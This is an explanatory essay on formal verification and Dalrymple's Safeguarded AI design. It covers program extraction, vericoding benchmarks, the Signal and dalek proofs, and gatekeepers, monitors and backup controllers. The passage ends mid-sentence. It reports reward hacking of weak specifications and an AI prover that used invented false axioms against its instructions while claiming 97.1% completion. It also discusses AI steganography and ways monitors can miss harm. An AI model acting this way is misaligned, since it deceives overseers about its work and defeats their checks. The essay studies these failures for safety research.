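Tegmark's group tried extraction directly in 2024. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, a method that automatically turns a trained network into a short Python program. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. At step i, the network computes

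h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the new item, h_i is the hidden state and y_i is the output. Training determines the functions f and g, which are small neural networks themselves.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect accuracy on the test data. Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, so it then converts the weights to a simpler equivalent set, which makes the extracted program much easier to read. When the task was to add the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step was full of constants such as 483 and 187. With this step, the program just stored five numbers and added them.

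The next step is to find structure in the hidden states. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states from a network that had learned to add two binary numbers, and found that they formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the output digit and the carry. In other tasks, the hidden states lie on a regular grid that represents whole numbers. For example, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.

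Once f and g are just tables of bits or whole numbers, MIPS searches for simple formulas that reproduce the tables. For binary addition, with b as the carry and c and d as the incoming digits, it found

output = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise.

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so this is the column addition taught in school, but in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, not just those in the test set. The proof took manual work, but it completed the sequence of learning, extracting and proving for one toy problem.

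MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and it missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the result suggests that roughly half of the learned algorithms could be extracted, from networks that were deliberately as simple as possible. MIPS failed on tasks such as finding the largest number so far in a list. It also failed to find the most common digit, because the networks stored that information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states.

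Language models are much larger than these networks. No task needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers, and even the largest network in the search range would have had fewer than 250,000 weights. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for writing proofs, has 671 billion, more than two million times as many. Language models also use a different architecture, the transformer, and there is little reason to expect their knowledge of, say, English idiom to form a few neat clusters. Michaud and colleagues call their work a modest first step and leave transformers and much larger networks to future research.

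### Asking a model to write the program and the proof

Tegmark's group has since turned to an approach in which a person writes a formal specification and a language model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. This doesn't require anyone to examine a neural network's internals. Tegmark calls the approach "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a person asks for a program in plain English and gets one that may have bugs.

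A correct version of the valve controller, with its specification and proof, takes six lines of Lean:

```lean
def valve (p r : Nat) : Nat :=
  if r ≤ 900 - p then r else 900 - p

theorem valve_safe (p r : Nat) (h : p ≤ 900) :
    p + valve p r ≤ 900 := by
  unfold valve
  split <;> omega
```

A person would write the line that begins with "def", which declares a function of the pressure p and the request r, and the statement of the theorem, which restates the original specification in Lean. The AI would write the program on the second line and the proof on the last two lines. In the proof, "unfold" replaces the name "valve" with its definition, "split" separates the two cases of the "if", and "omega", an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, settles both. Lean's kernel then checks the proof. Lean's natural numbers never wrap round, so a proof about a 16-bit processor would need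 a more careful model of its arithmetic.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver handles most of the routine logic, while in Lean the model has to build the proof out of steps like those above. One task is the binary addition that MIPS had extracted from a network. The program must take two lists of zeros and ones and return a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of theirs.

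Bursuc and colleagues tested nine language models with no special training. For most tasks, each model got five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

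The widely quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so a single model would have done noticeably worse. They also cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean rate leaves out another 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. The programs were typically under 100 lines long. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's rate was low because the models' training in Lean was mostly on mathematics rather than code.

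Proving a program correct is easier when it has already been written. DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark, consists of 782 Dafny programs with specifications, and the model only has to add the hints the solver needs to complete each proof. In June 2024 the best result was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. A little over a year later, Bursuc and colleagues reported 96%, but this again combines all their models. The fairer comparison is with their best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 89%, still a large improvement.

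Tan (2026) reports newer scores in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised. Tan's system divides a Lean problem into smaller goals and revises failed proofs. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, it raised a fixed model's success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. On a larger set, it solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Tan also made a benchmark from a real cryptographic library, and results on it were still weak in May 2026.

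### How a useless program can pass

The valve specification still accepts a controller that never opens the valve. Requiring the valve to open by exactly r whenever p + r is at most 900 would rule this out, but a program could still close the valve completely whenever the operator asked for slightly too much. Requiring p + v to equal 900 in those cases fixes this. By then, the specification is about as long as the program and contains almost the same information, so a misunderstanding about what the operator wants would probably appear in both.

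A specification error in the binary addition task is harder to spot. The benchmark defines a list's value as its first entry plus twice the value of the rest. If the specification didn't require every entry in the answer to be zero or one, a program could add 3 and 5 by returning a list containing only 8. That list has the correct value, so the verifier would accept a proof of it.

Such mistakes are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. When Tan rewarded models for every Dafny program that the verifier accepted, their success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but they had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models see the verifier's feedback as they worked,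 training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

These models were only optimizing for reward, but an AI with a harmful goal could exploit whatever a specification left open. For example, a program proven to sort a customer list correctly might also send the list to a stranger if the specification covered only the order of the output. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications as well as proofs, but he thinks people will still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what was intended. This checking becomes more important as proofs take less work to produce, and AI has not yet made it much easier.

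### Signal Shot

In April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation, an organisation Tegmark works with, announced Signal Shot together with the messaging service Signal and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Signal Shot is a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation. According to de Moura, Signal secures the messages of more than 100 million people. Bhargavan wrote in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) that the verification company Cryspen would contribute tools and expertise.

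Cryspen and Signal had already done some of the groundwork. After Signal published PQXDH in 2023, Cryspen helped analyse it. PQXDH is a protocol for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen later worked with Signal on another protocol, SPQR, from the start of its design.

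Two tools translate the Rust code into Lean. Charon extracts an intermediate version of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns that version into Lean functions. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data at any moment, so Aeneas can leave out most details of the computer's memory and represent each piece of code as an ordinary mathematical function.

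Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, illustrate the route with a small function from their work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. It finds the remainder when a number x is divided by 3,329, a prime used in post-quantum encryption, without doing a division:

q = 1,290,168 × x ÷ 2^32, rounded down

result = x − 3,329 × q.

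For x = 5,000, q is 1 and the result is 1,671. The Rust function works on 64-bit numbers and can crash if a calculation goes out of range, so the Lean translation returns either a number or a failure. The specification is:

for every x below 2 × 3,329, the function finishes without failing and returns the remainder of x divided by 3,329.

The proof takes two lines. Lean steps through the function, which leaves three arithmetic facts to prove: the second multiplication doesn't overflow, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the answer is correct. An automatic procedure proves all three. A proof of this kind would have exposed the wrap-around bug in the original valve program.

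In Signal Shot, people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs, according to Tegmark's slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026). Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain.

The project has three stages, the first of which has two parallel parts. In 1A, researchers describe Signal's protocols and a possible attacker mathematically and prove that the protocols are secure against that attacker. In 1B, they translate individual Rust functions and prove that each one computes what it should. Stage 2 connects these parts, because a secure protocol and correct arithmetic don't help if the code carries out the protocol's steps in the wrong order. Stage 3 covers how the software manages conversations and whether the protocols remain secure when they run together.

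Aeneas has limited support for Rust code that bypasses the language's safety rules, and none for concurrent code, in which several parts of a program run at once. People have to model such code by hand. This has been manageable for cryptographic routines, but it may cause more trouble in the later stages.

### The dalek library

The most advanced part of the work is the Beneficial AI Foundation's effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses in its encryption, with Verus. According to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), the developers reported that this took three people five months of focused work.

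According to the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, users have to trust Verus, the Rust compiler, the specifications, the hardware and Z3, the automatic solver that Verus relies on. Z3 is a much larger and more complicated program than Lean's kernel. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that extract secrets by measuring time or power consumption, random hardware faults, or bugs in unverified libraries. These exclusions matter in practice, because researchers have found bugs in verified cryptographic libraries before.

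A parallel project uses Aeneas to prove the library correct in Lean. According to the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, it covers one 64-bit configuration and a subset of functions, enough for typical cryptographic applications. Readers can skip the proofs, but they must trust the translation from Rust and the descriptions of any outside code.

Sun and colleagues had an AI system rebuild most of the Verus proof. They kept the executable code, the specifications of the library's public functions, and a trusted collection of definitions and arithmetic facts. Using Claude Fable 5, the system wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $466.99. The comparison with five months somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because it was given the public specifications and the trusted collection. But the system still saved a great deal on what used to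 be the most expensive part of verification.

An earlier version of the system reported that 97.1% of the proof was complete. But when Sun and colleagues audited the whole library by hand, they found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the AI had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. Another five proofs had caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The AI's instructions had forbidden both. The AI never broke a third rule, against changing the specification, which was the only one of the three that a program enforced. Sun and colleagues concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is an automatic check that rejects the work. The later version has eight gates, including one that stops the AI from copying the human proof out of the project's history.

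Experience at Microsoft also suggests that proofs are getting much quicker to produce. Ho and colleagues first needed about six months to verify one layer of a post-quantum encryption algorithm. By September 2026 an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, write and verify another entire algorithm. Their Lean development has 237,000 lines for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust, and few teams would write that much by hand. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for two algorithms already used in preview versions of Windows.

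Signal Shot as a whole is much less advanced. A June 2026 presentation by the Lean FRO (2026) still described it as a "public moonshot". Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a company blog post from around the same time, reported that Signal Shot was funding a proof of Signal's software and that the company was planning to take part. Tegmark had predicted in 2025 that Signal would become the first formally verified messaging app. The project's stated target is narrower. It covers the protocol and its Rust implementation, but an app also needs a screen, a keyboard and an operating system.

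### From mathematics to software in the world

AI has also become good at finding proofs in mathematics. In 2025 Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean. According to Tan, it has also solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for decades.

Long proofs have also become quicker to write, so length is less of an obstacle than it was when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their plan. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used an AI coding assistant to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker enforces rules about access to data, like those in Rust. De Moura reports that the work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days. According to the Lean FRO presentation, the same job would have taken an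 estimated five to six months without AI.

But a prover in mathematics usually starts with an agreed statement to prove, which software engineers lack. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits in one sentence: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. That statement is centuries old and will never need an update. Some mathematical statements are harder to formalise. Tan mentions a project in which expert mathematicians spent a month translating a single intermediate theorem into Lean before anyone could prove it.

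Cryptography comes close to this ideal because standards bodies publish step-by-step descriptions of its algorithms. Ho and colleagues copied the standards into Lean, line by line where they could, and tested the copies against official examples. Most other software has no such standard, and its engineers keep changing it, which can break the proofs. Tan adds that models have far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from.

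Most software, unlike a theorem about whole numbers, also interacts with its surroundings. Signal's encryption can work perfectly while spyware on the phone reads the messages off the screen. The specification for Tegmark's rocket would have to refer to fuel, thrust and the position of the space station, and the proof would need equations for how they change. AI agents could probably prove a great deal from those equations, but somebody would have to do experiments to check whether the real rocket obeys them.

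## Davidad's design: checking an AI's plans against a model of the world

Dalrymple's design starts with a model of the world, which a proof about a rocket or a power grid would need. People and AI systems write the model together. A more powerful AI must then prove, relative to the model, that a plan is safe before the plan can affect anything outside the AI's computer.

Dalrymple published the first version of the design in December 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, who argues in *The Open Agency Model* for giving important tasks to "open agencies" instead of "opaque, unitary agents". An open agency resembles an organisation whose departments do separate jobs and leave records that outsiders can inspect. In Dalrymple's version, one part learns how the world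 works, another plans, and another acts. He pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it. MuZero's developers didn't design its model for people to read, but Dalrymple wants one that people understand as well as they understand existing science.

Dalrymple called the design a compromise, or a contingency plan. He would prefer AI systems that people could trust as moral agents, but he feared that nobody would know how to build them in time. The design assumes that people can write a good enough model of the world and state conditions that rule out a catastrophe, that a computer can prove a plan meets those conditions, and that developers can train an AI to work within a time limit. If any of these assumptions was false, Dalrymple expected to find out before deployment, so that the project would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible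 when the AI can't find a proof, because its plan is then not carried out. But if the world model is wrong, the AI may find a proof anyway.

In 2022 Dalrymple imagined a single top-level plan that might involve building infrastructure across the planet. By February 2024 he was a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he wrote a more modest thesis. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed separate systems for separate tasks, such as running clinical trials, managing supply chains or balancing a power grid.

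### The steps, on a power grid

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from second to second to avoid blackouts. Operators keep spare gas turbines running in case a power station fails, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong. An AI controller might save some of that money by predicting how much spare capacity the grid will need each hour.

The first step is to build the world model. Its state might list the output of every power station, the charge in every battery, the flow along every line and the demand in every district. Its rules describe how these values change over the next few minutes, given the weather, any breakdowns and the controller's commands. AI systems read scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and sensor logs, and propose additions to the model. Human experts review every addition, much as programmers review one another's code. Dalrymple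 limits these AI assistants to roughly human ability so that people never have to argue with a superhuman AI about what the rules should be.

The people affected then agree on a specification. The template in the 2024 thesis compares two runs of the world model under the same weather, breakdowns and other outside events:

P(someone suffers harm with the AI in charge, but not with the AI doing nothing) < 1/10,000.

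For the grid, the harm could be a blackout within the next day, and "doing nothing" could mean that the present operators keep running it without the AI.

An AI can fail this specification even if it makes blackouts less frequent. Suppose that blackouts happen on 5 days in 10,000 under the present operators and on 3 days in 10,000 under the AI. If those 3 days are among the 5, the AI has caused no blackouts and passes. If they are 3 different days, the AI has caused blackouts on 3 days and fails, even though it has prevented them on 5. A proof can't show whether a country should turn down such a controller. Dalrymple therefore set aside part of the programme for designing ways for affected groups to choose specifications and acceptable risks.

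Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) proposed a more ambitious procedure for decisions that affect everyone, a bargain in which nobody ends up worse off than they would be without superintelligence. A commenter objected that some people think heretics deserve punishment, and would count any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss. If two such fanatics have different lists of heretics, and everyone is on at least one list, no change that helps anybody can satisfy both. This objection is serious for a plan that covers the whole planet, but it hardly matters for a power grid, because almost everyone wants the power to stay on.

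Once people have approved the model and the specification, a much more capable AI looks for a controller, which may be a neural network. This AI can be far more intelligent than people, so it works inside a computer that software engineers have also verified to be isolated. It trains the controller in the world model and searches for a proof certificate. If the proof fails, the checker can return a counterexample, which is a situation in which the controller would break the specification. Training then continues with that situation included. The gatekeeper lets the controller run the grid only when a verified proof checker accepts the certificate.

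Suppose the largest power station on a small grid supplies 400 megawatts, and the spare turbines take half an hour to start. If the station fails, a battery has to supply 400 megawatts for half an hour, which takes 200 megawatt-hours. The certificate could prove that the controller never lets the battery's charge fall below 200 megawatt-hours, and that with at least this much charge, the grid has a high enough probability of getting through a failure. The proof might use a function that scores how close each state is to failure.

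Dalrymple's August 2024 revision of *Safeguarded AI* also accepts weaker evidence. An AI could submit the record of a randomised calculation that is guaranteed to reach the right probability if it runs for long enough, and the checker would confirm that the AI had carried it out honestly. But a calculation that stops early can miss a rare combination of faults, so this evidence is closer to very thorough testing than to a proof.

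### The monitor and the backup controller

It may be too difficult to prove in advance that a neural network will behave well in every state. The 2024 thesis describes an alternative, the black-box simplex architecture, which checks each action just before the controller takes it. The architecture needs a simple backup controller that only has to return the grid to safety.

Suppose the battery holds 250 megawatt-hours and the AI proposes to sell 30. The remaining 220 would still let the backup controller handle a failed power station, so the sale goes ahead. If the AI proposes to sell 60, only 190 would remain, so the verifier rejects the sale and the backup controller takes over, stops all sales and starts the turbines. The backup also takes over if the verifier doesn't finish its check in time. Since the verifier had already proved at the previous step that the backup could recover, the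 grid never enters a state from which the backup can't recover. This is another proof by induction, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI chooses its actions.

All of this depends on the model's figures, so a runtime monitor compares the model with sensor readings, especially for the facts used in the proof. On this grid it would check how fast the turbines start, how much the largest power station supplies, and whether demand stays within the expected range. If thousands of households install solar panels that the model doesn't include, demand on sunny afternoons will fall below that range, and the monitor will switch control to the backup.

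But the backup controller's proof may depend on the same mistake. If a test shows that the turbines take 40 minutes to start instead of 30, the battery needs about 267 megawatt-hours, and a backup designed to keep 200 will fail too. A backup that charges the battery to 300 would be safe, provided the monitor detects the problem before a power station breaks down. The August revision calls for roughly this kind of backup, which performs less well but meets the specification in a wider variety of situations.

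Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks formal verification is overrated, liked the idea of runtime monitoring but said it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This objection is a good reason to avoid the word "guaranteed", but it isn't quite fair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong.

### Why the design uses imprecise probability

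For some events in the model, nobody can justify a single probability. Suppose the AI's plan is to switch off a spare turbine that the operators would have kept running. This will cause a blackout only if the wind drops sharply and a power station fails on the same day. According to the records, the wind drops sharply on between 1% and 2% of days, and a station fails on between 0.1% and 0.4%.

An ordinary probabilistic model requires a single probability for each event, perhaps 1.5% and 0.25%. If the two events are independent, the risk of both happening is about 1 in 27,000, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

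With imprecise probability, the model keeps the whole ranges by representing uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, and the proof has to hold for every distribution in the set. If the events are independent, the worst case is 2% of 0.4%, or 1 in 12,500, and the plan still passes. But a single storm might cause both events. If the engineers can't rule this out, the set must include distributions in which stations fail only on days when the wind drops. The worst case is then 0.4%, or 1 in 250, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan until someone establishes how storms affect power stations.

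There may be no records for other possibilities, such as what a saboteur will do or which laws a parliament will pass. Dalrymple argues that a model must include these possibilities, but without invented probabilities. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, give the example of a financial crisis that no price model predicts. They add that imprecise probability helps only with dangers people have thought of.

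The difficulty is deciding how large the set should be. A set that is too small may leave out the case in which a plan does harm, but if the set includes every disaster anyone can imagine, no useful plan will pass. A commenter on the 2022 post said that the proposal relied heavily on assuming a set between these extremes, and that if one exists, it should be possible to show it in a tiny example. Dalrymple agreed and said that such an example was on his list.

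Davidad's 2023 roadmap included a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* with imprecise probabilities. In a review about two years after the first post, one of the two people who had explained the plan wrote that nobody had built the game and that the lack of prototypes was their main concern. Another commenter, who had spent half a year studying the underlying theory with its co-inventor Vanessa Kosoy, couldn't work out what such a game would be. A small example would have been the easiest way to test the idea, so its absence counts against the plan.

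### Joining models, and what category theory is for

Engineers describe different parts of a grid with different mathematics. The frequency of the current changes smoothly, so they use differential equations. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so they use a list of states and rules for switching between them. They model breakdowns as random jumps with known probabilities. The 2024 thesis lists more than a dozen such modelling languages that Dalrymple wanted to unify.

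He also wanted models from different fields to fit together. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes when people use electricity, so a model of the power grid may need results from an epidemic model. People can easily make mistakes when they connect the two by hand. One model might give the average demand for each hour, while the other needs data on peaks that last ten seconds.

Dalrymple wanted a common set of rules with which experts could define whatever their own field needs, because a fixed list of everything in the world would never be complete. He looked for these rules in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect. With it, modellers can treat a model as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore most of what is inside. Category theory also provides a test for translations between modelling languages. Joining two models and then translating the result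 should give the same answer as translating each model and then joining them. If a translation passes this test, two groups can build their models separately and combine them without unexpected results.

Ideally, their proofs would combine as well. Suppose epidemiologists prove that in any lockdown their model allows, electricity demand never rises by more than 1,000 megawatts in an hour. Grid engineers prove that the power stays on as long as demand rises by no more than 1,200 megawatts in an hour. Together, the proofs show that the power stays on during any such lockdown, and neither group has to read the other's equations. If each proof allows a 1 in 20,000 chance of failure, the combined chance is at most 1 in 10,000.

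When Dalrymple wrote the thesis, a general method for this was still a research question. One obstacle is that random events and unpredictable choices are hard to combine, because the outcome depends on which comes first. An opponent who has to guess a coin toss beforehand wins half the time, but one who guesses after seeing the coin always wins. Similarly, a saboteur who acts after seeing the weather forecast is more dangerous than one who has to choose a day in advance. A modelling language therefore has to represent who knows what at each moment, which makes it harder to join models freely.

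Human experts would also have to understand the model well enough to audit it. According to Kolly and Segerie, Kosoy said that only three people fully understood her theory of imprecise probability. Kolly and Segerie also mention AlgebraicJulia, a software project that tries to make category theory usable by people who aren't mathematicians. The design needs such tools because a grid engineer's approval means little if the engineer can't read the model.

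### The strategy: making it rational not to race

A certified grid controller wouldn't protect anyone from an uncontrolled superhuman AI built elsewhere. But Dalrymple hoped that enough certified systems would persuade governments and companies that they had a good alternative to racing. These systems would earn money and make power grids and other infrastructure harder for a rogue AI to attack. Rivals could check each other's certificates without trusting each other, possibly using zero-knowledge proofs to keep the details secret.

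For this reason, the modelling language and the proof checker were to be open to everyone. The machine-learning work was to stay secret, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also help people with harmful specifications.

Dalrymple set two targets. The period in which people use superhuman AI only inside certified systems should last less than 15 years, and during that time the systems should provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He justified them with a simple game between two players, who each choose whether to build only certified systems or to race. A score of 0 means a catastrophic accident, and 1 means winning the race without one. If certified systems provide 16.9% of the value for ten years, a player can expect these scores:

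| | The rival builds certified systems | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds certified systems | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| The player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by matching what it expects the rival to do, whether that is cooperating or racing. An agreement to cooperate could therefore last, but only if each side believes the other will keep it. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected certified AI to take 30 years and provide only 3% of the value. On those figures, each player gets about 0.23 if both cooperate and 0.28 if both race, so neither would want an agreement. He hoped that a successful programme would change people's expectations to 13 years and 6%.

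The scores depend heavily on the assumption that unconstrained AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. Dalrymple based this figure on a mathematical argument that 50% is the least confident guess, not on evidence about AI. With his other assumptions unchanged, a player who puts the chance below about 34% does better by racing against a cooperative rival. At 10%, racing is worth 0.89, while cooperating is still worth 0.66. So the strategy works only if decision-makers on both sides already think AI is very dangerous, or if a treaty punishes those who race. Better certified systems help, but they can't offset a large disagreement about the danger.

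Dalrymple's 2023 roadmap also had a tight schedule. He wanted AI companies to commit to the plan by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium to start building it by 2029. ARIA has since changed direction, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work.

### Can anyone write the world model in time?

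Kolly and Segerie compared the world model in the original plan to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and thought it would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple believed it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer found this very implausible, and asked how anyone would prove that a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI was safe. The reviewer thought the plan would have to handle such cases to be useful.

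The 2024 thesis avoids much of the problem by choosing easier tasks, in areas that scientists already understand, where they can take good measurements and small errors don't quickly grow into large ones. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of components in the system, as it does with a power grid.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, gives a more general answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which draws on her discussions with him. She argues that a model's predictions can be imprecise as long as they are true. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and 50 degrees is safe, nobody needs the exact temperature or complete data about the system's starting state. Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. Its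 engineers couldn't model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could still win matches against people. This example shows that rough models can be useful, but not that they can support a proof, because the simulation had no proven limit on its errors.

Ammann applies the same idea to Dickson's objection that nobody can simulate a virus in a human body. She says one could instead check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This takes much less calculation than simulating a body. She accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies. But it covers only viruses infecting people, so a DNA sequence that makes bacteria produce a poison, or that destroys crops, could still pass.

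In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models both reliable in this sense and precise enough to be useful. He also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann agrees that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots. She replies that secure infrastructure would give a rogue AI fewer ways to do damage. This is a good reason to certify power grids, but it leaves out the systems that most people use and AI companies compete to build.

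### Is a proof over such a large model feasible?

Even a correct model may be too large for a proof. Existing methods often divide a system's possible states into a finite number of cells and examine each one. If a power grid has 100 batteries and engineers divide the charge of each into only ten levels, there are 10^100 combinations, far more than any computer could list. A commenter on the 2023 list argued that the cells must be large to make the calculation possible, and that the result then depends on how well the cells represent reality.

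Dalrymple replied that large cells make a bound less precise but needn't make it false. Suppose a cell contains every state in which a battery holds between 200 and 210 megawatt-hours. The chance of falling below 200 in the next few minutes might be 1% in the best of these states and 3% in the worst. A proof that uses 3% for the whole cell overstates the risk in some states but is still correct. If the cells are too large, the final bound will be too weak to show that the controller meets the specification, and the controller won't be deployed.

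This answers the worry about false proofs, but not the worry that no useful controller will ever pass. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods wouldn't scale well. He expected powerful AI to guide the search, since bad guidance can slow the search but can't make a false proof valid. Methods for verifying neural networks had also improved. According to Kolly and Segerie, they could handle about a hundred artificial neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. The design requires verifying only the controllers that the largest AI models produce, which are much smaller than the models themselves. Checking each action as it comes, as on the grid, makes the task easier still, because each proof has to cover only the next couple of steps.

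AI has become much better at finding proofs since then, which supports this part of his answer. He thought the harder part was a framework for building large models out of smaller ones, and AI has made less difference there. In 2023 Dalrymple gave the whole plan only about a 30% chance of working in time.

### Harm through effects the model leaves out

An AI could meet its specification and still do harm that the specification doesn't cover. In his 2023 list, Dalrymple proposes limiting such harm by penalising plans that make the world differ from how it would have been without the AI. But such a penalty can encourage the AI to interfere. Suppose the model predicts that, without the AI, people would use 30 gigawatts this evening. To avoid the penalty, the AI might switch people's heaters on or off to keep their use at exactly 30 gigawatts.

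His solution is to use a model that does not predict what people will do. It might only specify that they will use between 25 and 35 gigawatts, depending on their choices. For each possible choice, it then compares what happens with and without the AI. Forcing the figure to 30 would change the outcome by up to 5 gigawatts, while leaving people alone would change nothing, so the AI keeps its penalty lowest by not interfering.

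This works well in the example, but a commenter pointed out that every useful action has countless small effects on the future. The AI must be free to cause most of them but not, say, to spread propaganda, and Dalrymple hadn't defined a measure that separates acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. The 2024 specification is easier to state because it counts only harms that people have defined, but it therefore ignores any others.

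The same commenter asked about persuasion, since nobody knows how to define formally when an argument misleads people. Dalrymple answered that the powerful AI never gets to make such arguments, because it may submit only a controller and a proof. He added that it could not plan a campaign of persuasion using a model that contains little information about human behaviour. He conceded that somebody could deliberately add a detailed model of how people respond to language, but he treated this as misuse, which governments would have to prevent by controlling large computers.

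A malicious AI might also hide a message in the details of a plan. Dalrymple would limit how complicated plans can be, and Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The AI could then choose only between giving that solution and giving none, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would be very secure, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, so Ammann also allows a looser rule that limits how much information the AI's choice of solution can carry.

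Physical side effects are harder to exclude. Suppose the grid model leaves out the temperature of the transformers. A controller could save money by running them hot, which could ruin their insulation without causing a blackout for two years. The monitor wouldn't detect this, because it compares sensor readings with the model's predictions, and the model doesn't predict transformer temperatures. Dalrymple and Ammann both recommend approving a system for a short period and then checking it again. That would limit the damage if an engineer happened to inspect a transformer between approvals, but the system would still qualify for a certificate under the same model.

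## Proving a bound on the chance that a learned controller fails

The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's design would let a controller run only with a certificate that proves an upper bound on its chance of causing harm. Control theorists can already produce such certificates for small systems by finding a function that gives every state a score. If the score tends to fall over time and is very high in every failed state, the system will probably never fail, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on the chance that it does.

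### A score that doesn't rise on average

The method began with systems that have no randomness. Friction makes a swinging pendulum lose energy, so we know without calculating its path that it can never swing higher than its starting energy allows. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this reasoning in the 1890s. Like the pendulum's energy, a Lyapunov function falls as the system moves, so if its value starts below a certain level, it stays below that level. If every unsafe state has a value above that level, the system never fails.

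This condition is too strict for a system with random disturbances, since a gust of wind can add energy to a pendulum. Control theorists therefore require only that the function doesn't rise on average. A supermartingale certificate is a function V of the state x that meets three conditions:

- V(x) is never negative.
- From any state that isn't unsafe, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x).
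- V(x) is at least M in every unsafe state, where M is some positive number.

To get a bound from these conditions, imagine freezing the system as soon as it fails. The expected value of V then never rises, so after n steps it is still at most V(start). Let P be the chance that the system has failed by then. In the cases where it has failed, V is at least M, and in all the others V is at least 0. The expected value of V is therefore at least P × M, which gives

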